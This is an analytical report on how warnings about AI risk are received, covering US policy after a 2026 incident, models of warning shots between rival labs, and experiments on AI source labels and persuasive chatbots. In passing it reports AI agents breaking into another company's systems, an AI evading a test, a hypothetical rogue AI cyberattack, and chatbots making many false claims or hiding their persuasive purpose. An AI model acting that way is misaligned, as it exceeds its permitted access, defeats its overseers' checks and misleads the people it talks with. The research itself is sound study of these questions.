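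The Trump administration rejected a slowdown before the September warnings were fully under way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause", because China would not do so. Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same day, so Bessent was not responding to him. After the warnings, Trump also rejected guardrails.

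On 29 September, however, the White House and leading AI companies agreed a voluntary accord on safety, 17 days after Amodei called for companies to pace development. But the administration had already chosen a voluntary approach. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework with the companies building the most advanced AI. The warnings may well have hastened the accord, but they did not persuade Trump to accept binding rules.

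The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. Governments usually prepare such agreements over months, and there is no good evidence that the insiders' warnings led to this one. If the dialogue ever produced limits that both sides could check, it would weaken Bessent's objection.

On 14 September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. By the end of the month, the only measure that could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on the cost of electricity, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). On 9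 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance legislation on data centres' effect on electricity bills.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is the strongest sign so far that people act politically on their worries about AI, although the question combined the two subjects, so the figure includes voters who cared only about a nearby data centre. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Candidates in both parties had campaigned on AI mainly by talking about jobs, utility bills and children's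 safety, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

Some of what Democrats have done since does concern loss of control. House committee leaders have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* The summer's incident may well have prompted this request. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee responsible, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Other members want a mandatory "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders, the senator who interviewed Claude, has proposed a law against superintelligence. Not all of these ideas are new. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill on the most advanced AI models in June.

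To pass any of these bills, the 56 Democratic senators need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this as a chance for lighter regulation. The threat of a veto also makes support for the bills harder to interpret, because a politician can back a strict law without expecting it to take effect.

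State laws depended less on Washington and on the warnings. National Law Review expects the laws of California, Illinois and three other states to remain the standard that companies must meet. States had been legislating on AI for years before the warnings of 2026. Jacobson and colleagues studied AI laws from 2019 to 2022 in three states, including Illinois, and in 2023 state legislators introduced 191 AI bills, of which 14 became law. The warnings may have strengthened later laws.

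Concern about children had also built support for regulation before the summer's incident. In March, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that evidence of harm to young chatbot users had produced rare agreement between the parties. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, called it a "Bernie to Bannon" coalition. The incident therefore can't account for all of that support.

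### Whether warning shots change minds

In August 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubted that a frightening incident would make governments act sensibly. They gave their reasons in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people time to respond. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, which would make the disaster easy to explain away. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could say that the real danger was misuse and that they needed to build a better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning shot would lead to limits on superintelligence only if people were already worried about it.

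Scientists still debate whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but even that possibility did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. By contrast, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials had wanted to do so all along.

*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that early alarms can spoil later ones. The name refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for saying that a chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises a concern too soon, others rightly dismiss it, and by the time it is justified they are used to ignoring it. If this is right, it is a particular problem for warnings from AI systems. For years, chatbots have agreed that AI is dangerous, so listeners may have learned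 to ignore them before one has anything new to report.

The response to the summer's incident partly fits this pattern. Bessent treated China as the greater danger, and the bill that advanced fastest in Congress was about electricity. But people did not explain the incident away entirely. The heads of rival companies backed Amodei's call to slow down, and members of Congress asked to hear about future incidents within two days. The COVID comparison is also weaker here because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, whereas OpenAI itself said its agents had broken into another company's systems.

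The larger claim is hard to test, because Yudkowsky and Soares could explain almost any response. Most Americans were already worried in polls taken before the summer, so the two could say that a strong response showed the worry had prepared people, or that a weak one showed it had not been deep enough. Their point about preparation is easier to check. The British shutdown amendment, Obernolte's bill and Trump's voluntary framework all existed before the September warnings. As with Iraq, politicians seem to have used plans they already had.

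A worse incident might prompt policymakers to do more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical example in which a rogue AI system carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people, after which countries agree to restrict the training of new systems. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race to argue that a warning shot changes little unless it also changes what the racers stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for the damage.

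In that model, a warning shot can even speed up the race. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its own AI would cause a disaster and a 20% chance that its rival's would. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, winning the race reduces the expected harm by 10 units. If a warning shot convinces the company that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, winning reduces the expected harm by 100 units, so a company that fully believes the warning has more reason to hurry. The conclusion depends on each company thinking itself the safer one, which is plausible.

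### Why rivals may not believe a sound warning

Companies may also ignore a warning because it comes from a competitor. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses this problem using a model of two laboratories. Each has a private early warning system, such as a set of tests for dangerous behaviour. Each must decide whether to start a safety project that would take time or money, and whether to show its evidence to the other.

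In a hypothetical example, laboratories A and B both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI will be dangerous. Either would join a shared safety project if it put the chance above 30%. Neither would stop alone unless it put the chance above 80%, because the other would take the lead.

A's tests give an alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. The alarm goes off, so A's estimate of the chance that the danger is real rises from 10% to 50%. That is high enough for a shared project but too low for A to stop alone, so A tells B. If B knew that A was simply reporting its tests, B would also reach 50%, and both would join the project.

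But A would benefit if B slowed down, so B suspects that A would send a warning 60% of the time even if there were no danger. B therefore gives the warning a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 9, and raises its estimate of the probability of danger to only about 14%. B carries on, and so does A. The evidence was sound, and both would have acted on it together if B had believed it.

The paper calls the result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the physics term for a system's tendency to stay in its present state after conditions have changed. Here that state is the race. Laboratories fear losing their place in it, so the level of risk they require before acting stays too high.

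A can make its warnings even less credible by showing B only its most alarming results. If A runs 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Because B knows this, it will discount even a real alarm if it suspects that A is choosing what to share. According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. But a rival with similar technology presumably also has the most to lose by stopping.

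Some of the assumptions are realistic. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post based on several sources, reports that leading laboratories keep some safety research to themselves, but explains their reasons with less confidence. Altman's complaint about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" shows that rivals suspect each other of exaggerating. OpenAI would probably be just as suspicious of a warning from Claude, because Anthropic trains Claude.

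In September, however, Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. An endorsement is easy to give, so this doesn't refute the model, but it does show that rivals don't dismiss every warning. The model also includes only two laboratories. It leaves out governments, employees who resign and speak publicly, and outsiders who could check the evidence, any of whom could give B a reason to believe A.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers how outside checks might help two companies keep an agreement to go slowly. In its model, either company can cheat and build a lead before the other finds out. If the danger is small enough, no agreement lasts. If it is large enough, an agreement can last no matter how slowly the companies detect cheating. In between, an agreement holds only if they detect cheating quickly enough. An evaluator working inside each company, such as the research group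 METR, could help them detect it sooner. But a race remains possible in all three cases, since each company has reason to race if it expects the other to.

Governments could instead impose a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common limit on the share of their effort that goes into research would lengthen that period to 69 months. If only one laboratory held back, the others would gain as much as before from speeding up, so the race would not slow. A laboratory that fully believed a warning could therefore do little about it without its rivals or a government. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two cases.

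## Experiments that label a message as coming from an AI

Readers may react to the source of an AI's warning more than to its evidence. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same text with different source labels. Labeling a text as AI-written often makes people rate it slightly lower, but it usually has less effect on whether the text changes their opinions. Hardly any of the texts were about AI, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to an AI system's warnings about AI.

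### Changing only the label

To test whether a message's stated author affects how convincing readers find it, a researcher can give everyone the same column about speeding, tell a random half that a police officer wrote it and tell the other half that a chatbot did. If the officer and the chatbot each wrote their own column, readers might find the officer's more convincing either because they trust officers more or because it was better written.

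*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind usually use only human-made items, so they measure the effect of the label but not the effect of the real author. They therefore can't show whether machines write better or worse than people. An AI could lose some readers because of its label and gain more with a better argument, but a label experiment would detect only the loss.

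The loss of trust also depends on what else people think they are seeing. The same paper describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either a person or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If warnings work like Airbnb profiles, a chatbot's warning would lose more trust in a news feed full of human experts than in a broadcast with no other speakers.

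### Why ratings can fall while opinions hold

In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, designed to look like a BBC News page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For a random half, a line at the end said that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

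A rating is a judgement of the text, while support for a policy also depends on a person's politics, income and experience of the welfare system. Suppose a one-point drop in perceived accuracy lowers support by a fifth of a point. The label would then lower support by about 0.03 points, too little for even this large experiment to detect, since its margin of error was about 0.09. Readers can also weigh an argument for themselves, so someone who distrusts ChatGPT may rate the article as less accurate and still like the idea that nobody would have to choose between heating their home and buying food.

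But Wang and colleagues asked about support only once, after everyone had read the article, so their experiment can't show whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label couldn't have made it less persuasive.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, asked 1,601 Americans for their opinions on a policy before and after they read an AI-written message in favour of it. Each person read about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about one point more with the human label than with the AI label, and the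 AI label and no label differed by 0.1 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The AI label could have reduced the message's effect by up to 2.9 points, or about 30%, compared with the human label, and by up to 1.7 points compared with no label. The comparison with no label is a weaker test of how people respond to an AI author, because 31% of those who saw no label had guessed that an AI wrote the message, and many others were unsure.

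The experiment's conditions also favoured the AI label. It called the AI an expert, which few real labels do, and this may be why even ratings of accuracy held up, unlike in the British experiment. The researchers also deliberately picked policies on which people had weak views, whereas many Americans have already told pollsters that AI danger worries them. Older participants who saw the AI label moved about three points less than those who saw the human one, so the average effect of zero may hide a group that is harder for an AI to persuade.

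Familiarity with AI may reduce the effect of the label. Before showing the article, Wang and colleagues told half of their participants what generative AI is and that news organisations had started using it. The results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points in this group, compared with 0.24 among people who had not read the explanation. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and this was one of many combinations they tested, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, experiments from 2023 and 2024 overstate how much a label would damage an AI's credibility today.

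### Vaccines, vaping and politics

Health researchers have mostly measured how people rate messages. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested messages encouraging people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The researchers selected the best messages written by the language model GPT-3 and compared them with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Without labels, people rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and better argued. In a further study with labels, participants gave lower ratings to messages labeled as coming from an AI.

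Part of that gap could reflect the CDC's reputation, since a named health agency carries more authority than an anonymous human author. But *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023) reports that the AI-labelled messages also did worse than messages with no label, so the label itself seems to have had some negative effect.

Lim and Schmälzle ran two experiments on anti-vaping messages. In the first, 142 adults aged 18 to 24 rated 15 messages written by an AI and 15 tweets written by people, using statements such as "This message discourages me from wanting to vape". Half the participants saw labels that accurately identified the source of each message.

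| Average rating out of 5 | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI messages | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| Human tweets | 4.18 | 4.21 |

The labels reduced the AI's lead from 0.13 points to 0.02. That change was statistically significant, but neither the AI's fall nor the humans' rise was significant on its own. When participants ranked all 30 messages from best to worst, the labels made no significant difference. Lim and Schmälzle suggest that ranking so many messages may have been too tiring.

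In their second experiment, Lim and Schmälzle therefore asked 183 adults to choose only the five best messages. Among people with average attitudes to AI, those who saw labels chose about 2.1 AI messages, compared with about 2.6 for those who did not. They report this drop only for people with moderately negative attitudes, but the estimates for people who were warmer or more hostile to AI were similar, though less precise. Among the most hostile people, labels lowered ratings of the human messages at least as much as ratings of the AI messages, and neither fall was distinguishable from chance. This matters for warnings about AI because people who fear AI might be expected to reject anything it produces.

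Neither experiment measured whether anyone vaped less. A health agency choosing between posters might reasonably care about a lead of 0.13 points, but ratings are weak evidence that a message will change people's habits.

Palmer and Spirling's 2023 study, *Large language models can argue in convincing ways about politics, but humans dislike AI authors*, found the AI's arguments easier to read and more positive in tone than human ones, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that the study also shows that an AI label makes people view arguments less favourably. As with vaccines, people who dislike the author may still be persuaded by the argument.

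Some studies have found that labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. Noels and colleagues cite work by Teigen and others that found this for political arguments. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" weakened corrections of false health claims, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a person. The safest conclusion is that a label sometimes makes a message less persuasive, but usually only slightly when the argument is good.

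*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour, but AI did less to change what people intended to do. In one-way communication, such as a newscast, AI had more effect on behaviour than humans did, which would be encouraging for an AI that broadcasts a warning. But the meta-analysis can't isolate the effect of a label, because comparing an AI newscaster with a human one can also involve different voices, faces and scripts.

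Labels seem to reduce belief more for images than for written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling a social media post that had an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made it removes the reason to believe in the flood. An argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on its author in that way. A warning about AI could resemble either the argument or the photograph. If an AI argues that companies should test their systems before release, readers can judge the argument themselves, but if it claims to have noticed itself evading a test, its statement is the only evidence they have.

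### AI warnings on false news

In the studies so far, the AI was an author. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested warnings from an AI, which is closer to the case of an AI system warning about AI. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw eight social media posts, four of them false, and said how much they trusted each one and how likely they were to share it. In four of the five groups, the false posts had a warning label from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. The fifth group saw no labels.

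All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts. The effect ranged from 0.27 standard deviations of people's overall trust scores for the platform's warning to 0.43 for the AI's. People rated each post on a five-point scale, and the AI's warning lowered trust by about as much as if one answer in three had dropped by one point. The platform's warning was equivalent to about one answer in five dropping by a point.

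The evidence that the AI's warnings worked better than the others is weak. The AI's advantage over the platform and other users was statistically significant only before Horne corrected for the number of comparisons, and its advantage over fact-checkers was never significant. Horne also calls the AI the most effective at discouraging sharing in the abstract, but in the detailed results it did about as well as fact-checkers and the platform. Most participants were unwilling to share false posts even without a warning, so warnings had little room to reduce sharing.

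The effect of the warnings varied considerably with participants' trust in the news media. Horne scored each participant's trust in news organisations from −6 to 6, and the average was about −1.5. The table uses his regression results to estimate how much each warning reduced trust in the false posts, on a scale from −4 to 4, for people one standard deviation below and above that average.

| Warner | Low trust in news (score −4) | Higher trust in news (score 1) |
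|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Other users | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Platform | 0.07 | 0.62 |

People who trusted the news responded about equally to all four warnings. Among people who distrusted it, the AI's warning had more than twice the effect of any other, a statistically significant difference. For example, someone who thinks journalists and fact-checkers are on the same side may respond to a warning from an AI even though one from a fact-checker will hardly affect them.

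Horne cites a conflicting 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, in which fact-checkers were the best at discouraging people from sharing false stories and AI was the worst. The results may differ because the public's opinion of AI improved between 2020 and 2023, or for other reasons.

Even if Horne's result is sound, it only partly applies to warnings about AI risk. The AI in his experiment was always right, because professional fact-checkers had already established which posts were false. Its warnings were a few words long, and to accept them, people only had to doubt what they were reading. Accepting an AI's warning about losing control of AI means believing something new and alarming, which no fact-checker can settle in advance.

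### Neutral, or unable to understand

People seem to expect a machine to be neutral, since it has no party, career or friends to protect. Communication researchers call this the machine heuristic. People also seem to expect that a machine won't understand what it is talking about, at least when the subject is human life.

Horne's result is consistent with people seeing AI as neutral, but he did not ask participants whether they did. In the table, the AI's warning worked about equally well on everyone, while warnings from the other sources lost their influence on people who distrusted the news. The AI's warning may have been more effective overall only because those people did not count the AI as part of the media.

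The vaccination results fit the other expectation better. Karinshak and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI label helped health messages only when they explained how to do something, not why. Participants in that research believed that AI lacks the consciousness needed to form goals and intentions. They also cite a study in which people were less inclined to wear masks or keep their distance when an AI had generated the COVID-19 data they saw, because they associated the data with numbers rather than lives. A warning that AI could kill people is mostly about why something matters, and AI appears to be least effective at delivering that kind of message. If so, a chatbot would be better at explaining how to spot a voice-cloning scam than why extinction would be bad.

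Some of the distrust may come less from doubts about AI's understanding than from a belief that no person supervised it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted headlines with an AI label, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed AI had done all the work. If the same assumption affects AI warnings, stating that named scientists had checked a warning might make people trust it more, though some of that trust would be in the scientists.

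Both expectations could change when the subject is AI itself. People who see a machine as neutral about a rumour on Facebook may not see it as neutral about AI, particularly if they know which company built it. They may also think a chatbot knows little about vaping because it has no lungs, but they might wrongly credit it with inside knowledge of AI. An AI warning about AI could therefore seem less neutral and more expert than an AI warning about anything else, and the existing experiments can't show which change would matter more.

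How neutral a machine seems probably also depends on what people know about its instructions. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted briefly in July 2026 with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

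| What participants saw | Average change in opinion (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said so. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would rather hear from a human, but it does suggest that they care more about an AI's purpose than about the fact that it is an AI.

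A listener who believes that Anthropic trained Claude to sound worried about AI might discount its warning in the same way. But the drop would probably be smaller than half, because an instruction to hide one's purpose would make any speaker look bad, and an AI that warns openly is not hiding anything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the intent, the method and the concealment together, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the drop.

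### The missing experiment

The messages in these experiments were about vaping, vaccines, false news or public policy. The survey by Noels and colleagues groups research on persuasive language models into five main areas (public health, politics, online shopping, misinformation and charity), none of which is the danger of AI. The one exception seems to be Zhang's Weibo experiment, which included an AI among its apparent sources but has no published findings. So there appear to be no results yet on how people respond when a warning about AI is labelled as coming from an AI.

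A fairly simple experiment could fill the gap. It would need at least four groups of readers, one for each combination of two warnings and two messengers.

| | Warning about AI | Warning about antibiotic resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Label: an AI system | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Label: a university scientist | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Each warning would be about 150 words and recommend a policy, such as independent safety tests before release. It would avoid phrases like "machines like me", so the words could stay the same whoever appeared to be speaking. The label would come before the text, as in a broadcast.

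Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show whether a warning about AI does worse when it comes from an AI. The antibiotic groups would show whether the subject is to blame. If *Y* is the average change in opinion in each group, the quantity of interest is

(*Y*₁ − *Y*₃) − (*Y*₂ − *Y*₄)

Suppose the AI's warning about AI moves people 5 points and the scientist's moves them 8, while on antibiotics the AI's warning moves them 7 points and the scientist's 8. The AI trails the scientist by 3 points on AI but only 1 point on antibiotics, so 2 points of its disadvantage come from speaking about AI. If that difference were close to zero, the existing experiments on vaccines and policy would be a good guide to warnings about AI. A clearly larger disadvantage on AI than on antibiotics would suggest that people suspect an AI of having a stake in the matter, and a clearly smaller one would suggest that they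 credit it with inside knowledge.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about (5.6σ/δ)² people, where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers after adjusting for their earlier opinions. The results of Gallegos and colleagues imply that σ is about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take (5.6 × 15 / 3)², or 784 people in each of the four groups, a little over 3,100 in all. Detecting a difference of 2 points, as in the example, would take more than twice as many.

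Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the AI label's effect was negligible, because failing to find an effect would not have shown this. They decided in advance that any effect smaller than 3.7 points would be too small to matter, then showed that the true effect very probably lay within that limit.

Adding a group that read no warning would show whether the texts persuaded anyone. A second group could see the AI's warning with the name of the AI's maker, and a third could see it with the question that prompted it, since people may react differently to a warning that someone asked for. After recording everyone's opinions, the researchers could ask participants how neutral and how knowledgeable the messenger seemed, which would test the two expectations directly.

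A real petition and a follow-up a month later would be as useful here as in tests of a warning's content, but few people sign petitions, so the samples would have to be large. If 5% of people who read a warning about AI attributed to a scientist signed, and 7% of those who read one attributed to an AI did, reliably detecting the difference would take about 2,200 people in each group.

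## Experiments in which people talk with a persuasive AI

Unlike a radio clip or an article, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections. Researchers have tested persuasive conversations with chatbots on tens of thousands of people. Talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes often moves people's opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, more than a short written message or a skilled human usually does. But most of the change fades within months, and a chatbot can be just as persuasive when it is wrong. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on the dangers of AI.

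### Talking compared with reading

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues in areas such as housing, immigration and tax. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across all the versions tested, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start.

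Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and by 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. This suggests that a chatbot would do more to convince Ruth than a clip of the same chatbot on the radio. But reading 200 words takes about a minute, and the conversations lasted several times as long, so the chatbot had more time to make its case. To find out whether the exchange itself matters, researchers would have to compare a conversation with an article containing as many arguments.

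*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026), however, describes research in which long conversations with bots worked no better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their result contrasts with those of smaller studies, and size may explain the difference. If the standard deviation of people's answers is about 15 points, as in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, an experiment needs 2 × (2.8 × 15 / 3)², or 392, people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point advantage for conversation, and a smaller one could easily miss it.

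Chatbots have also been more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested both on the policy of letting illegal immigrants qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some Americans watched a video of up to a minute in which a person argued for the policy, while others discussed it with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3, though the chatbots again had more time.

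### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. These included instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or ask about their views before arguing. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and asking about views first both did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, using details such as age and politics, added less than half a point.

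The models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, with each extra claim associated with a rise of about 0.3 points, but their claims were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% and raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. People therefore heard about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

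The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more claims that were false but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that warned people about AI could therefore be truthful without becoming much less persuasive. It is harder to predict how truthful it would be without special care. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on this research, notes that chatbots were less accurate when supporting right-wing positions, so accuracy can depend on which side a chatbot takes.

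Facts may not always be the best approach. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction telling the AI to persuade with information and found no overall benefit. It made little difference to the persuasiveness of Claude and Grok in their first experiment, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Warnings about AI also depend heavily on forecasts, and a chatbot can cite far more facts about what AI systems have already done than about what they will do.

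### Against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on British policies, compared with a non-political chat.

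| Persuader | Average effect (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

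The AI seems to have won mostly by writing faster. Its average reply was 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. A chatbot speaking aloud on television would lose this advantage, because it could say only as much in a minute as a human guest.

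The people being persuaded could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This study also measured action, which is rare. In its last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Giving away pennies they have just received is much easier for people than writing to a senator about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their own earlier research on political actions such as signing petitions, in which conversations full of information were less effective. The chatbot that is best at changing people's beliefs about AI may therefore not be the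 best at getting them to act.

### Whether people knew it was an AI

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants in the 2026 study whether their partner was a human or an AI, or ask them which they thought it was. Many who talked with the AI must have guessed, since no person can type 294 words in a second. But the study can't show how well an AI persuades people who are certain they are talking to one, so it is mainly evidence of how persuasive the AI's arguments are.

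In the 2025 experiments, the consent form told people they might talk with an AI, so they had more reason to expect one. Knowing that the speaker is a machine evidently doesn't prevent a large effect on opinions. The clearest evidence comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI and opinions still moved by about 13 points.

Knowing what a chatbot is trying to do might make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing their chatbot's instructions halved its effect. But David Rand, who has studied chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, told the journalism site Nieman Lab about an unpublished experiment in which his team warned people that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief, and the AI was just as persuasive. One possible reason for the difference is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's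 chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose.

### How long the effect lasts

In the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month.

In September 2026, the researchers again questioned 2,782 participants in the contest with the debaters, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 to divide, about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the second donation.

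Two points is still an effect, and few studies of persuasion follow people for so long. But if the effect of a chatbot's warning about AI faded at the same rate, a voter who heard the warning in January would have lost most of that effect by a November election.

### Out of conspiracy theories and into them

Changes in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with the chatbot. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average and was no higher two months later.

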